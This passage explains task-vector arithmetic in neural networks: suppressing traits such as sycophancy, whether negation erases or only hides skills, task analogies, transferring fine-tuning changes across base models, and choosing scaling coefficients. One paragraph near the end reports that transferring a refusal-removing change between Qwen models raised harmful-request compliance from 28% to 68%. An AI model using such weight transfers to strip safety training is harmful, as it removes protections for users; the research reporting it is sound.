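In a model with three weights, τ₊ might be (0.3, 0.2, 0) and τ₋ might be (0.3, −0.2, 0). The difference τ₊ − τ₋ is (0, 0.4, 0). Subtracting a multiple of it from the base model leaves the first weight unchanged, whereas subtracting τ₊ itself would change that weight more than any other.

How well c cancels depends on how closely the two datasets match. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, the difference contains length as well as sycophancy. If the base model rarely flatters, fine-tuning on frank answers hardly changes its weights, so τ₋ is short and most of c remains. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to writing style, taking the difference between models trained on contrasting styles.

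In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared plain negation with the contrastive method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave the models instructions designed to bring out a trait, and another language model scored the answers from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100. The maths column shows the percentage of school-level word problems solved. The unedited Llama solved 77.1% and the unedited Qwen 78.5%.

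| Model and trait | Trait, unedited | Trait, plain negation | Maths, plain negation | Trait, contrastive | Maths, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 75.9 | 1.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 75.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 76.7 | 24.9 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 24.5 | 79.7 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 33.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 74.6 |
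| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.5 | 79.8 | 5.8 | 80.4 |

The contrastive method suppressed the trait more in all six cases, but in two of them the model lost most or all of its ability to do maths. One of these failures would not have shown up on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score fell only from 71.8 to 70.9 after the "evil" edit, well within the 95% rule.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast, because the plain vectors came from longer training at a higher learning rate, and the contrastive ones were multiplied by factors of 4 to 18. Perin and colleagues also chose the settings that increased each trait most and then reversed the sign, so a smaller coefficient might have suppressed the trait without ruining maths performance. They used both methods as baselines for their own technique, which builds a weight change from activations without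 fine-tuning and kept maths scores above 72 in all six cases.

Subtracting several traits at once is harder here too. When Perin and colleagues subtracted all three plain vectors from Llama, its maths score fell to 32.9 and its hallucination score was 44.7, compared with 26.0 when they subtracted the hallucination vector alone. Qwen's maths score held up much better, at 74.0.

### Suppression or erasure

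A common objection to negation is that it only stops a model from showing a skill, which can still be recovered. This is true for anyone who has the task vector τ and knows λ, since they can add λτ back and restore the original weights, apart from rounding errors. It is harder to say whether someone who has only the edited model could recover the skill.

Guessing among ten digits would give about 10% accuracy, but the edited CLIP ViT-L/14 got 2.7%. It can score that far below chance only if its outputs still depend on which digit is in the picture, so the edit can't have erased all the information about digits. In the robot experiments, Wang and colleagues retrained the policy on a suppressed skill and concluded that subtraction had masked it in a way that is quick to reverse, but they tried this with only one skill.

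Most of the other evidence concerns different editing methods. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a very small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. Training only the reconstruction stage can suppress a feature in the output while the compressed version still contains it. Negation changes every layer, so it may not work this way. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models with a behavioural edit built into their weights. Later fine-tuning could bring the old behaviour back even though it reversed at most 2% of the edit, so checking that the edit is still in the weights doesn't prove that the behaviour is still gone.

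*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which used 12 unlearning methods, not including negation, to make image classifiers forget one class. The team identified internal features specific to that class, copied their values from the original model into a middle layer of the edited one, and amplified them. With several methods, this raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 100%. But it also raised accuracy from 0% to 99.6% in a model retrained from the pre-trained weights without that class. Only resetting whole layers kept accuracy at 0% throughout.

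Jang and colleagues take this to mean that the features come from pre-training and that retraining doesn't remove them. The test is also limited because the copied values come from a model that recognises the class. Recovery therefore shows that the later layers can still use this information, but not that the edited model still produces it. Since even retraining fails the test, failing it doesn't show that a method merely suppresses knowledge of the class.

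*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning" and proposes retraining as the standard. Under this standard, an edit counts as unlearning only if the edited model resembles one trained without the data, no matter how rarely it gives the forbidden answers. Plain negation does not meet this standard on TOFU. It matches the retrained model's extraction score on the forgotten authors, but a statistical comparison of the two models' outputs still easily distinguishes them. The negated model also loses knowledge of the retained authors, which is itself a large difference from the retrained model.

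*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, gives the usual reply that complete erasure is hard to guarantee and may damage the model, so preventing harmful outputs is a more realistic goal. This goal suits a company that wants a less toxic chatbot and keeps the weights private, since users can't retrain the model. But if anyone can download and fine-tune the weights, or the law requires deleting someone's data, low accuracy on the target task isn't enough. The developer would at least need to test how quickly retraining restores the skill, compared with how quickly a model that never had the skill learns it.

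## Carrying a skill to new data or another base model

Suppose a company wants a model to tell favourable restaurant reviews from unfavourable ones. It has thousands of restaurant reviews without labels, and its only labelled reviews are of products. A task analogy builds the missing task vector from three others:

τ_D = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Task D is judging restaurant reviews, and task C is judging product reviews. Task A is predicting the text of product reviews, and task B is predicting the text of restaurant reviews, neither of which requires labels. As in contrastive steering, subtracting A's vector from B's should remove what they share, leaving only the change from product reviews to restaurant reviews.

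The formula is exact if every task vector is the sum of a part for the kind of text and a part for the objective. With p for products, r for restaurants, w for predicting words and s for judging sentiment, the analogy gives:

(p + s) + (r + w) − (p + w) = r + s

Both p and w have to cancel. In a model with three weights, let p = (0.2, 0, 0.1), r = (0, 0.3, 0.1), w = (0.1, 0.1, 0) and s = (0, 0.1, 0.4).

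| Vector | Parts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| τ_A | p + w | (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) |
| τ_B | r + w | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) |
| τ_C | p + s | (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) |
| τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) | r + s | (0, 0.4, 0.5) |

Real tasks rarely split this neatly into text and objective. "Cold" may be praise for a fridge but a complaint about soup. If learning this use of "cold" as a complaint adds 0.2 to the first weight, the true τ_D is (0.2, 0.4, 0.5), and the analogy misses the 0.2 because the model can't learn it from the other three tasks. In general, each vector may have an extra part e that belongs only to its combination of text and objective. The analogy is then off by e_C + e_B − e_A − e_D. Later theoretical work derives conditions under which combining task vectors this way provably works on a task without training data.

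### The 2022 tests of analogies

Ilharco and colleagues ran this test with reviews from Amazon and Yelp, treating each site in turn as the one without labels. For three sizes of T5, they compared the analogy with fine-tuning on the other site's labels and with fine-tuning on the target site's own labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Target and model | Other site's labels | Analogy | Target site's labels |
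|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, T5-small | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| Yelp, T5-base | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Yelp, T5-large | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Amazon, T5-small | 87.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Amazon, T5-base | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Amazon, T5-large | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

The analogy helped in all six cases and usually closed about half the gap or more. But the gap was at most 2.5 points, because a model that can classify product reviews already classifies restaurant reviews well.

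The winning edits weren't strict analogies either. Ilharco and colleagues used one coefficient for the sentiment vector and another for both text-prediction vectors, and found that a higher weight on sentiment always worked better. In the notation above, the edit is:

λ_1τ_C + λ_2(τ_B − τ_A) = λ_1s + λ_2r + (λ_1 − λ_2)p

The word-prediction part w still cancels, but some of the auxiliary site's part p stays in the model whenever λ_1 is larger than λ_2. Trying 11 values for each coefficient also means using held-out data to choose among 121 models. If that data included labelled reviews from the target site, the method needed some target labels, though not for training.

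A second test used photographs and hand-drawn sketches of the same 125 kinds of object. The researchers split the kinds into two halves, which gave four groups of pictures, and built a vector for each group from the other three. For example, the vector for sketches of lions would be the vector for sketches of dogs plus the vector for photographs of lions minus the vector for photographs of dogs. Averaged over the four groups and three CLIP models, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points over the base model, about as much as from collecting and labelling a hundred pictures from the target group.

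Almost all of this gain was on sketches, which improved by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 0.5 for photographs. CLIP was already good at photographs, which left less room for improvement. The comparison with the unedited model doesn't show whether adding the "sketches of dogs" vector alone would have worked as well. Separate coefficients mattered less here, adding only 0.7 points while requiring about a hundred times as many evaluations. The best coefficients averaged 0.32, 0.32 and 0.28, close to the equal weighting of a strict analogy.

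The paper's most striking results come from a preliminary test on pictures of kings, queens, men and women. Combining task vectors from three of the categories raised the largest CLIP model's accuracy on the fourth from zero to 96–100%, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about one point. However, the researchers trained every category under the same class name, "something", so that CLIP couldn't rely on words from its pretraining. A model trained to label queens "something" may well give kings the same label without any analogy.

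### Why a task vector fails on another base model

All of these task vectors came from one base model. Developers keep releasing new base models, and people who fine-tuned an old one would like to add their existing task vector to the new one instead of fine-tuning again. Sometimes they can't fine-tune again because they had to delete the training data.

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) transferred task vectors between two CLIP ViT-B/16 models that had the same architecture but different pre-training data. Adding the first model's task vectors to the second at λ = 1 lowered accuracy on all four tasks, including by 22 points on house numbers and 7.6 on satellite images. The house-number vector also lowered accuracy on a control task by 16 points.

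One reason a task vector can fail on another base model is that separately trained models have their neurons in different orders. Suppose model A has one neuron that responds to red and a second that responds to round shapes, with outgoing weights (3, 5), so its output is 3 × red + 5 × round. Model B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with weights (5, 3), so it computes the same function. If fine-tuning A on a task where colour matters more produces the task vector (2, 0), adding it to A gives 5 × red + 5 × round, as intended. Adding it to B gives 3 × red + 7 × round, which strengthens the response to shape instead. The correct vector for B is (0, 2).

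Two separately trained models also differ in ways that no reordering can fix, since each may have learned features that the other lacks.

### Adding a chat vector to a sibling model

The problem largely disappears when one base model was made by further training the other. Developers often adapt an English-centred language model to another language by continuing its pre-training on text in that language. The resulting model predicts text well but doesn't follow instructions. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted the weights of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, from those of its chat version. They then added the difference to a Llama 2 that they had trained further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese.

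This is ordinary addition of two task vectors that start from the same θ0. The Chinese model is θ0 + τ_Chinese, so adding the chat vector gives θ0 + τ_Chinese + τ_chat.

The edited 13-billion-weight model scored 7.03 out of 10 on 80 translated questions judged by GPT-4. Fine-tuning the Chinese model on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers instead gave 6.13, and combining that fine-tuning with the chat vector gave 7.37. A Korean model scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with Korean fine-tuning. No one had put a Chinese Llama 2 through the full chat training, so we can't tell what share of that training's benefit the chat vector transferred. The closest comparison is in English, where a 7-billion-weight Chinese model with the chat vector scored 7.04 and the original chat model scored 7.91.

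The chat vector also carried over a habit of answering in English. Huang and colleagues saw this most clearly in Chinese-LLaMA, a public model that other developers had adapted to Chinese:

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B with | Score out of 10 | Answers in Chinese, general questions (%) | Answers in Chinese, safety test (%) | Unsafe answers on insults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese fine-tuning | 7.58 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
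| Chat vector | 7.07 | 65.0 | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| Half the chat vector | 4.61 | 100 | 99.9 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning and chat vector | 7.86 | 66.3 | 48.1 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning and half the chat vector | 7.89 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 |

Halving the chat vector restored the model's Chinese output but lost much of the instruction following and safety, unless the model had also been fine-tuned in Chinese. Adding the vector to a model fine-tuned in the new language therefore takes little extra compute, but using it instead of that fine-tuning is riskier.

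Developers still use the recipe. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) applies it to Qwen3 models further trained on Cantonese. The 8-billion-weight version scored 3.18% higher than the official model, but a 30-billion-weight version scored 2.55% lower. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) transfers reasoning training the same way, with a scaling coefficient.

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports successful transfer from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1. It considers both "recycling" an old update on a new release and "backporting" a new update to an old one. The CLIP transfer went badly, so a shared name and architecture don't guarantee success. Success probably depends on whether the new release was trained starting from the old weights or from random ones.

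### Reordering the neurons

For models pre-trained separately, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues proposed TransFusion, which looks for the reordering of one model's neurons that best matches their weights to the other's. It then reorders the task vector the same way before adding it. If P_ℓ is the matrix that reorders layer ℓ, that layer's part of the task vector, τ_ℓ, becomes P_ℓ τ_ℓ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ, where P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ accounts for the reordering of the previous layer's outputs.

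Matching neurons takes extra care in transformers, the architecture of CLIP and nearly all language models. Their attention layers consist of several "heads" that work in parallel, and a reordering that mixes neurons from different heads changes what the network computes. TransFusion, which requires no data, therefore first matches whole heads by their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the neurons, and then matches neurons within each pair of heads.

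In the CLIP test, Rinaldi and colleagues turned the losses into gains of 5.0 points on satellite images, 3.6 on house numbers, 1.1 on traffic signs and 0.2 on textures, with almost no change on the control task. Their method avoids the damage but transfers little of the skill. On satellite images, the second model started at 49%, and fine-tuning typically brings such a model above 95%, so the transfer achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain.

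### Filtering the vector and matching activations

Most of the later methods come from the same group in Modena, and they all use some data from the task. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradFix, which uses a few labelled examples to estimate whether each weight of the new model should go up or down. It keeps the entries of the old task vector that agree with these estimates and sets the rest to zero. If all the estimates were correct, a small enough edit would lower the new model's loss on the task. With only a few examples, some estimates will be wrong, so a lower loss is likely but not guaranteed.

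With one labelled example per class, GradFix raised average accuracy on five image tasks from 54.5% to 64.5%. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached about 59.9%, so roughly half of the gain comes from the labels alone. When Rinaldi and colleagues took the signs from the new model's true task vector, accuracy rose to 85.7%. Those signs already contain much of the information needed for the task, so this result is weak evidence that the old vector contains most of the skill. Flipping every disagreeing entry to the true sign raised accuracy further, to 92.9%, even though the old vector then supplied only the sizes of the changes.

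Theseus, described by Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, replaces reordering with rotation. It runs the same inputs through both base models and records the activations entering and leaving each layer. It then finds the matrices R_in and R_out that best turn the old model's activations into the new model's while preserving lengths and angles. The new task vector for a layer is:

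τ_B = R_out τ_A R_inᵀ

Read from right to left, this expression converts the new model's input into the old model's coordinates, applies the old update, and converts the result back. Reordering is the special case in which each neuron maps to exactly one neuron in the other model. With rotation, a feature stored in a single neuron in one model can be spread over many in the other, and the two layers can have different widths.

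Ariadne, the most recent of these methods, transfers changes in activations instead of changes in weights (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026, *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*). It measures how fine-tuning changed the old model's activations after each block of layers, rotates those changes into the new model's coordinates, then uses regression to find a weight update in the matching block that produces them. The models can therefore differ in depth as well as width.

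The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the eight CLIP tasks. In the tests between two ViT-B/16 models, GradFix and Theseus used 20 examples per class. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the gain from transfer divided by the gain from fine-tuning the new model directly.

| Method | Transfer | New base model | After transfer | Fine-tuned directly | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
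| Plain addition | ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 92.3 | 1% |
| TransFusion | ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16 | 60.3 | 61.5 | 92.3 | 4% |
| GradFix | ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16 | 60.3 | 73.7 | 92.3 | 42% |
| Theseus | ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16 | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 | 47% |
| Theseus | ViT-B/16 to a wider version | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 34% |
| Ariadne | ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | 73.9 | 84.5 | 94.6 | 52% |
| Ariadne | ViT-L/14 to ViT-B/16 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 93.2 | 46% |

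Plain addition looks harmless here because the researchers chose the best λ for each method, and a coefficient near zero does no damage.

The figures for Theseus are less certain than they appear in the table. For the transfer from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, the Theseus paper reports a gain of 6.6 points, but the Ariadne paper, by largely the same researchers, reports a gain of only 1.7 for Theseus with the same number of calibration batches. A transferred vector may still be useful as a starting point. In one test, a model that started from a Theseus edit performed as well after 50 fine-tuning steps as the plain base model did after 150.

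Almost nothing transferred on two of the tasks in Ariadne's averages. Accuracy on car models didn't change in either direction, and accuracy on indoor and outdoor scenes rose by at most 0.2 points, although direct fine-tuning adds about nine. These tasks have the most classes, so there may be too few calibration pictures per class.

In language models, how well the transfer worked depended heavily on the skill. Rinaldi and colleagues transferred instruction following from the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 to the 1.5-billion-weight one and raised its score from 25.4 to 43.5, almost level with the 43.8 of the official instruction-tuned model. Transferring from the larger model to the smaller one kept 89% of the gain. Mathematical reasoning barely transferred. The 1.5-billion-weight maths model scores 14.6 points higher than its base on school-level problems, but transferring the change added only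 1.2 points to a larger model and 0.9 to a smaller one. Instruction following may transfer more easily because it mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has.

Transferring a change from one model to another can also undo safety training. Researchers took a small Qwen chat model that no longer refused harmful requests and transferred that change to a larger one. The share of harmful requests that the larger model didn't refuse rose from 28% to 68%.

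### Platonic Task Arithmetic

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, also transfer the effect of fine-tuning, but measure it only at the model's output. For a set of pictures and class names, they record how much fine-tuning changes the cosine similarity between a CLIP-like model's vectors for each picture and each class name. With 300 pictures and ten class names, this gives a 300-by-10 table, whatever the model's architecture. They call the table a descriptor, and descriptors from any two models can be compared directly.

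To transfer the skill, they solve for a matrix M that changes the new model's picture vectors f so as to reproduce the descriptor:

f_new = (I + λM)f

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves f unchanged. In most of the models, the picture vector comes out of a final weight matrix W, so the edit replaces W with (I + λM)W. The model keeps its size and speed. Adding two skills means adding their matrices, and removing one means subtracting its matrix. The method requires unlabelled pictures and class names from each task.

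The name refers to Plato's cave. Park and Cho hypothesize that each model's task vector is a shadow of one object that all models share. Their measurements support a weak form of this hypothesis. Descriptors of the same task from different models had an average cosine of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for different tasks in the same model. The part specific to each model was about as large as the shared part.

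The experiments covered six families of CLIP-like models and the usual eight tasks. Each target model received two skills from two other families. Across 3,360 combinations, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 79.1% on one task and 72.6% on the other, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Random tables of the same size reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 32%, so the gains come from the content of the descriptors.

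Park and Cho report that 80% and 74% of the gain survived the transfer. These percentages are relative to what the target model gains from its own descriptors through the same one-layer edit, so they aren't comparable with the shares in the table above. Full fine-tuning would probably improve the target model more, so the transferred gain is likely to be a smaller share of that improvement.

For models with the same architecture, Park and Cho could also compare their method with transfers of weights:

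| Method | Gain on first task (points) | Gain on second task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight changes | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Theseus | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GradFix (uses labels) | 13.7 | 16.9 |
| One-layer edit | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Small trained adapter | 22.0 | 20.0 |

The adapter is a LoRA update trained to reproduce the same descriptors, which takes about ten minutes on one GPU for each pair of tasks. It reduces ImageNet accuracy less than the one-layer edit does. Someone who has the pictures can also train the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, or label the pictures and fine-tune on them. Both methods gained more on the target tasks than the adapter did. But imitation lost 5.3 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100, the second control task, and fine-tuning lost 2.7, compared with 0.5 for the adapter. The advantages of descriptors are therefore that they preserve other skills and avoid labelling.

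Transfer again failed on car models and on indoor and outdoor scenes. Even the target's own descriptors added only about two points on these tasks, and descriptors from other models added nothing.

The edits carry over to new data. In one test, Park and Cho added matrices for two collections of aerial and satellite images and measured accuracy on a third collection they hadn't used. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 76.1%, though one matrix alone gave 75.5%. But the analogy formula did not work with descriptors.

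## What the scaling coefficient does

The scaling coefficient sets how far an edit moves the weights, but papers use the letter λ in several different formulas. Most often, one λ multiplies the sum of the task vectors, as in the addition formula given earlier. Some papers give each task its own coefficient:

θ_new = θ0 + λ_1τ_1 + λ_2τ_2 + … + λ_Tτ_T

Others multiply the average of the vectors, which adds a division by T:

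θ_new = θ0 + (λ/T)(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_T)

The table applies all three to the three-weight example from earlier, whose task vectors are (0.4, −0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3).

| λ multiplies | Value | Change to the base weights |
|---|---|---|
| the sum | λ = 0.5 | (0.25, 0, 0.15) |
| the average | λ = 0.5 | (0.125, 0, 0.075) |
| the average | λ = 1 | (0.25, 0, 0.15) |
| each vector separately | λ_1 = 0.5, λ_2 = 1 | (0.3, 0.1, 0.3) |

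The effect of a reported coefficient λ depends on whether it multiplies the average of the task vectors or their sum. With T tasks, λ = 1 on the average gives the mean of the fine-tuned models, as does λ = 1/T on the sum. With 20 tasks, λ = 1 on the sum gives a point 20 times as far from the base model as that mean.

Methods that alter the task vectors before adding them make coefficients even harder to compare. De Jorge and colleagues searched for the best coefficient for several methods on the same 20 CLIP tasks. Plain addition did best at 0.10, while five methods that first prune or reshape the vectors did best at values from 0.4 to 1.8. STAR, which keeps only the main directions of change in each weight matrix, did best at 1.8. That is 18 times the coefficient for plain addition, yet the two methods had nearly the same accuracy, 76.1% for STAR and 76.0% for plain addition. One possible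 explanation is that STAR's coefficient multiplies the average of the 20 vectors, which would be the same as multiplying their sum by 0.09. But the paper writes both methods as sums, so this is a guess.

Ilharco and colleagues used a single λ for the sum because separate coefficients take too long to search. They tried 21 values between 0 and 1. With one coefficient for each of eight tasks, the same grid would have about 38 billion combinations.

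### The best λ in a simple model

A small calculation illustrates why the best λ falls as the number of tasks grows, though real networks only roughly meet its simplifying assumptions.

Suppose the loss on task t is quadratic around that task's fine-tuned weights, with a minimum of zero there. Let a = τ_tᵀH_tτ_t be its curvature along τ_t, where H_t is the Hessian. The base model is one task vector away from the minimum, so its loss is a/2. Suppose also that the curvature along each of the other T − 1 task vectors is ra, and that all cross terms between different vectors vanish. Then r measures interference. The other vectors don't affect task t when r = 0, and when r = 1, adding one of them in full raises the loss on task t as much as leaving out τ_t does.

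After the edit, the model is missing a share 1 − λ of τ_t and contains a share λ of every other vector. Its loss on task t is:

L_t = (a/2)[(1 − λ)² + (T − 1)rλ²]

The first term falls as λ rises from 0 to 1, because the model gets more of the vector it needs. The second term is interference, which grows with λ². Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(1 − λ) + 2(T − 1)rλ = 0, so the best coefficient is:

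λ* = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)r)

Substituting λ* back into the loss gives 1 − λ*, in units of the base model's loss. The best coefficient is thus also the share of the possible improvement that the merged model keeps. With r = 1/3:

| Tasks | λ* | Loss at λ* | Loss at λ = 1 | Edit beats the base model up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | λ = 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.33 | λ = 0.60 |
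| 20 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 6.33 | λ = 0.27 |

With two tasks, adding the task vectors at full strength (λ = 1) hurts performance only slightly. With eight, it more than doubles the base model's loss, but scaling the same vectors by λ = 0.30 reduces the base model's loss by 30%.

The last column is always 2λ* because the loss is a parabola in λ and is equal at 0 and 2λ*. Adding tasks also makes the parabola steeper. If λ differs from λ* by d, the loss rises by d²/λ*. To stay within 0.05 of the lowest loss, λ has to be within 0.19 of the best value for two tasks, but within 0.08 for twenty.

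When r = 1, the formula gives λ* = 1/T, which is plain averaging, so averaging is best only when the vectors interfere heavily. The best model lies beyond the average, further from the base, when r is below 1, and between the base and the average when r is above 1.

The assumption about cross terms fails most clearly for related tasks. If two task vectors are identical, adding both with λ = 0.5 reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, and the loss is zero. The formula with r = 1 also gives λ* = 0.5, but it predicts that half the loss remains. In addition, the formula predicts loss, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy.

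### Coefficients found by search

Ilharco and colleagues found that scaling coefficients from 0.3 to 0.5 were close to the best in many of their experiments, which summed at most eight vectors. The best value varied a lot between sets of tasks, so they recommended tuning it for each set. The simple model's 0.30 for eight tasks is at the bottom of their range, but this isn't evidence for the model, because a different r would give a different value. The model's useful prediction is that the best coefficient falls as the number of tasks rises from eight to twenty, and de Jorge and colleagues did find a much lower value for twenty.

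The table shows their best coefficients for plain addition. The last two columns, calculated from these, give the equivalent coefficient on the average and the value of r that would make the formula exact.

| Models | Vectors | Best λ on the sum | On the average | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, image classification | 20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Laser-scan encoders, four sensors | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
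| Image encoders, four different kinds of task | 4 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

For the 20 CLIP tasks, the search moved in steps of 0.05, so the best coefficient it found, 0.10, is within one step of the 0.14 in the illustration. If the task vectors are orthogonal and equally long, a coefficient of 0.22 would put the merged model as far from the base as a single fine-tuned model. The best merged model is less than half that far away, so holding the distance constant as tasks are added would make the coefficient too large.

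The two sets of four tasks show that the number of tasks alone doesn't determine λ. For the laser-scan encoders, the best coefficient was lower than plain averaging's 0.25, even though four vectors should interfere less than twenty. The base model matters too. When de Jorge and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoders from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, instead of a model built for those four tasks, they used a coefficient of 0.10. They chose it by comparing internal features, not by measuring accuracy on the tasks.

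Some researchers reuse a published value. In *MOMO*, Purohit, Gajera and colleagues (2026) merged three encoders, each trained on about four million pictures from a different camera orbiting Mars. They took λ = 0.3 from the 2022 paper, slightly below the 1/3 that would average three vectors. They then tried values from 0.1 to 1.0, and performance stayed mostly flat before falling at the high end on most datasets.

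This is weaker evidence for a safe default than it seems, because Purohit and colleagues trained the merged encoder further on each task before testing it. That training could have compensated for a poor coefficient, so the result may not hold for a model used straight after the edit.

### Long and short vectors

The laser-scan result is probably related to the lengths of the task vectors. The CLIP vectors all came from the same fine-tuning recipe and have similar lengths. De Jorge and colleagues found that the longest of the 20 in a ViT-Base model had a length of 2.79, while the shortest in their mixed set of vision tasks was about 12 in the same type of encoder. Lengths also varied widely within both the mixed set and the laser-scan set.

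A variant of the simple model shows how one long vector can lower λ for every task. With four tasks and r = 1/3, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.50 and a loss of 0.50. If one vector becomes three times as long and the Hessians stay the same, its interference with each of the other tasks becomes nine times as large, because the loss it adds grows with the square of its length. The base model's loss on the long vector's own task also grows, so interference from the other vectors is smaller relative to that loss. With each task's loss still measured in units of the base model's loss on that task, the single coefficient that minimizes the average loss drops to 0.26, and the average loss rises to 0.74.

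Separate coefficients would help in this case. The best values, 0.10 for the long vector and 0.59 for the other three, reduce the average loss to 0.53. But the task with the long vector then keeps only about 15% of its possible improvement.

Correcting for length has been less successful in practice. De Jorge and colleagues shrank every vector in the mixed set, layer by layer, to the length of the shortest. The merged model reached 87.8% of the fine-tuned models' performance, compared with 87.7% for plain averaging and 88.6% for a single tuned λ. The comparison favours the tuned λ, since the shrunken vectors had no overall coefficient to adjust. Still, the result suggests that a task may need a large change to the weights, in which case shrinking its vector removes part of the skill.

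Unequal vector lengths are associated with poor merges. Among several subsets of the mixed tasks, every method did best on labelling the parts of a scene and estimating depth, the pair with the shortest and most similar vectors. Results were worse whenever the subset included reconstructing human bodies in 3D, which had a much longer vector. That task is also the least similar to the other two, so length may not be the only cause.

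### Training vectors that tolerate any coefficient

Instead of looking for the right coefficient, one can train vectors for which many coefficients work. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering*, tested this on image classifiers that learn groups of classes one after another and can't keep the earlier pictures. For each new task, they trained a LoRA update δ_t starting from the current model θ_{t−1}, then added a multiple of it:

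θ_t = θ_{t−1} + α_tδ_t

This coefficient follows another convention because it multiplies only the newest vector, which starts from the model merged so far rather than the original base. For example, keeping a running average of the models requires α_t = 1/(t + 1), which shrinks with each task.

To see what determines sensitivity to α, Liu and colleagues expanded the loss on the earlier tasks to second order:

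L_old(θ_{t−1} + αδ_t) ≈ L_old(θ_{t−1}) + α gᵀδ_t + ½α² δ_tᵀHδ_t

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the old-task loss. The linear term can shift the best coefficient. The quadratic term determines how sharply the loss curves as α changes, and it grows with the square of the vector's length.

The method uses the diagonal Fisher information in place of the full Hessian, which takes too much computation. For each weight i, F_i is the average squared gradient on the earlier tasks. The measure of interference is q = Σ F_iδ_i², which is large when the new vector changes weights that mattered for those tasks.

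One paper defines plateau width as the share of 20 coefficients, from 0 to 0.95, that give nearly the best accuracy on all the tasks seen so far. If nine of the 20 come within one percentage point of the best, the width is 0.45.

Their method, Proximity Regularized Merging, adds a penalty to the training loss:

β(‖A − A_0‖² + ‖B − B_0‖²)

A and B are the two LoRA matrices, A_0 and B_0 are their starting values, and β sets the strength of the penalty. B starts at zero, so the update BA does too, and the penalty keeps the update small. Liu and colleagues added the penalty to P&M, an earlier method that randomly stretches and shrinks the task vector during training and then calculates α from Fisher information.

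The table shows results for ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renderings of 200 kinds of object, split into ten tasks. Accuracy is the average over the ten stages, measured at each stage on all classes seen so far. Plateau width uses the one-point tolerance, and interference is q, expressed in thousandths.

| Training | α | Accuracy (%) | Plateau width | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
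| Plain LoRA | 1 | 76.7 | 0.38 | 63.9 |
| P&M | 0.8 | 82.3 | 0.44 | 45.1 |
| P&M | calculated | 85.6 | 0.44 | 45.1 |
| LoRA with penalty | 0.8 | 85.6 | 0.84 | 4.9 |
| P&M with penalty | 0.8 | 86.4 | 0.91 | 3.3 |
| P&M with penalty | calculated | 86.0 | 0.91 | 3.6 |

Calculating the coefficient instead of fixing it at 0.8 added 3.3 points without the penalty but subtracted 0.4 with it. The penalty had a larger effect when the starting model was CLIP, where it shrank the gap between the two ways of setting the coefficient from 16.8 points to 1.4. It also improved all seven methods of merging the vectors tested on CLIP and narrowed the spread between the best and worst from 17 points to just over two.

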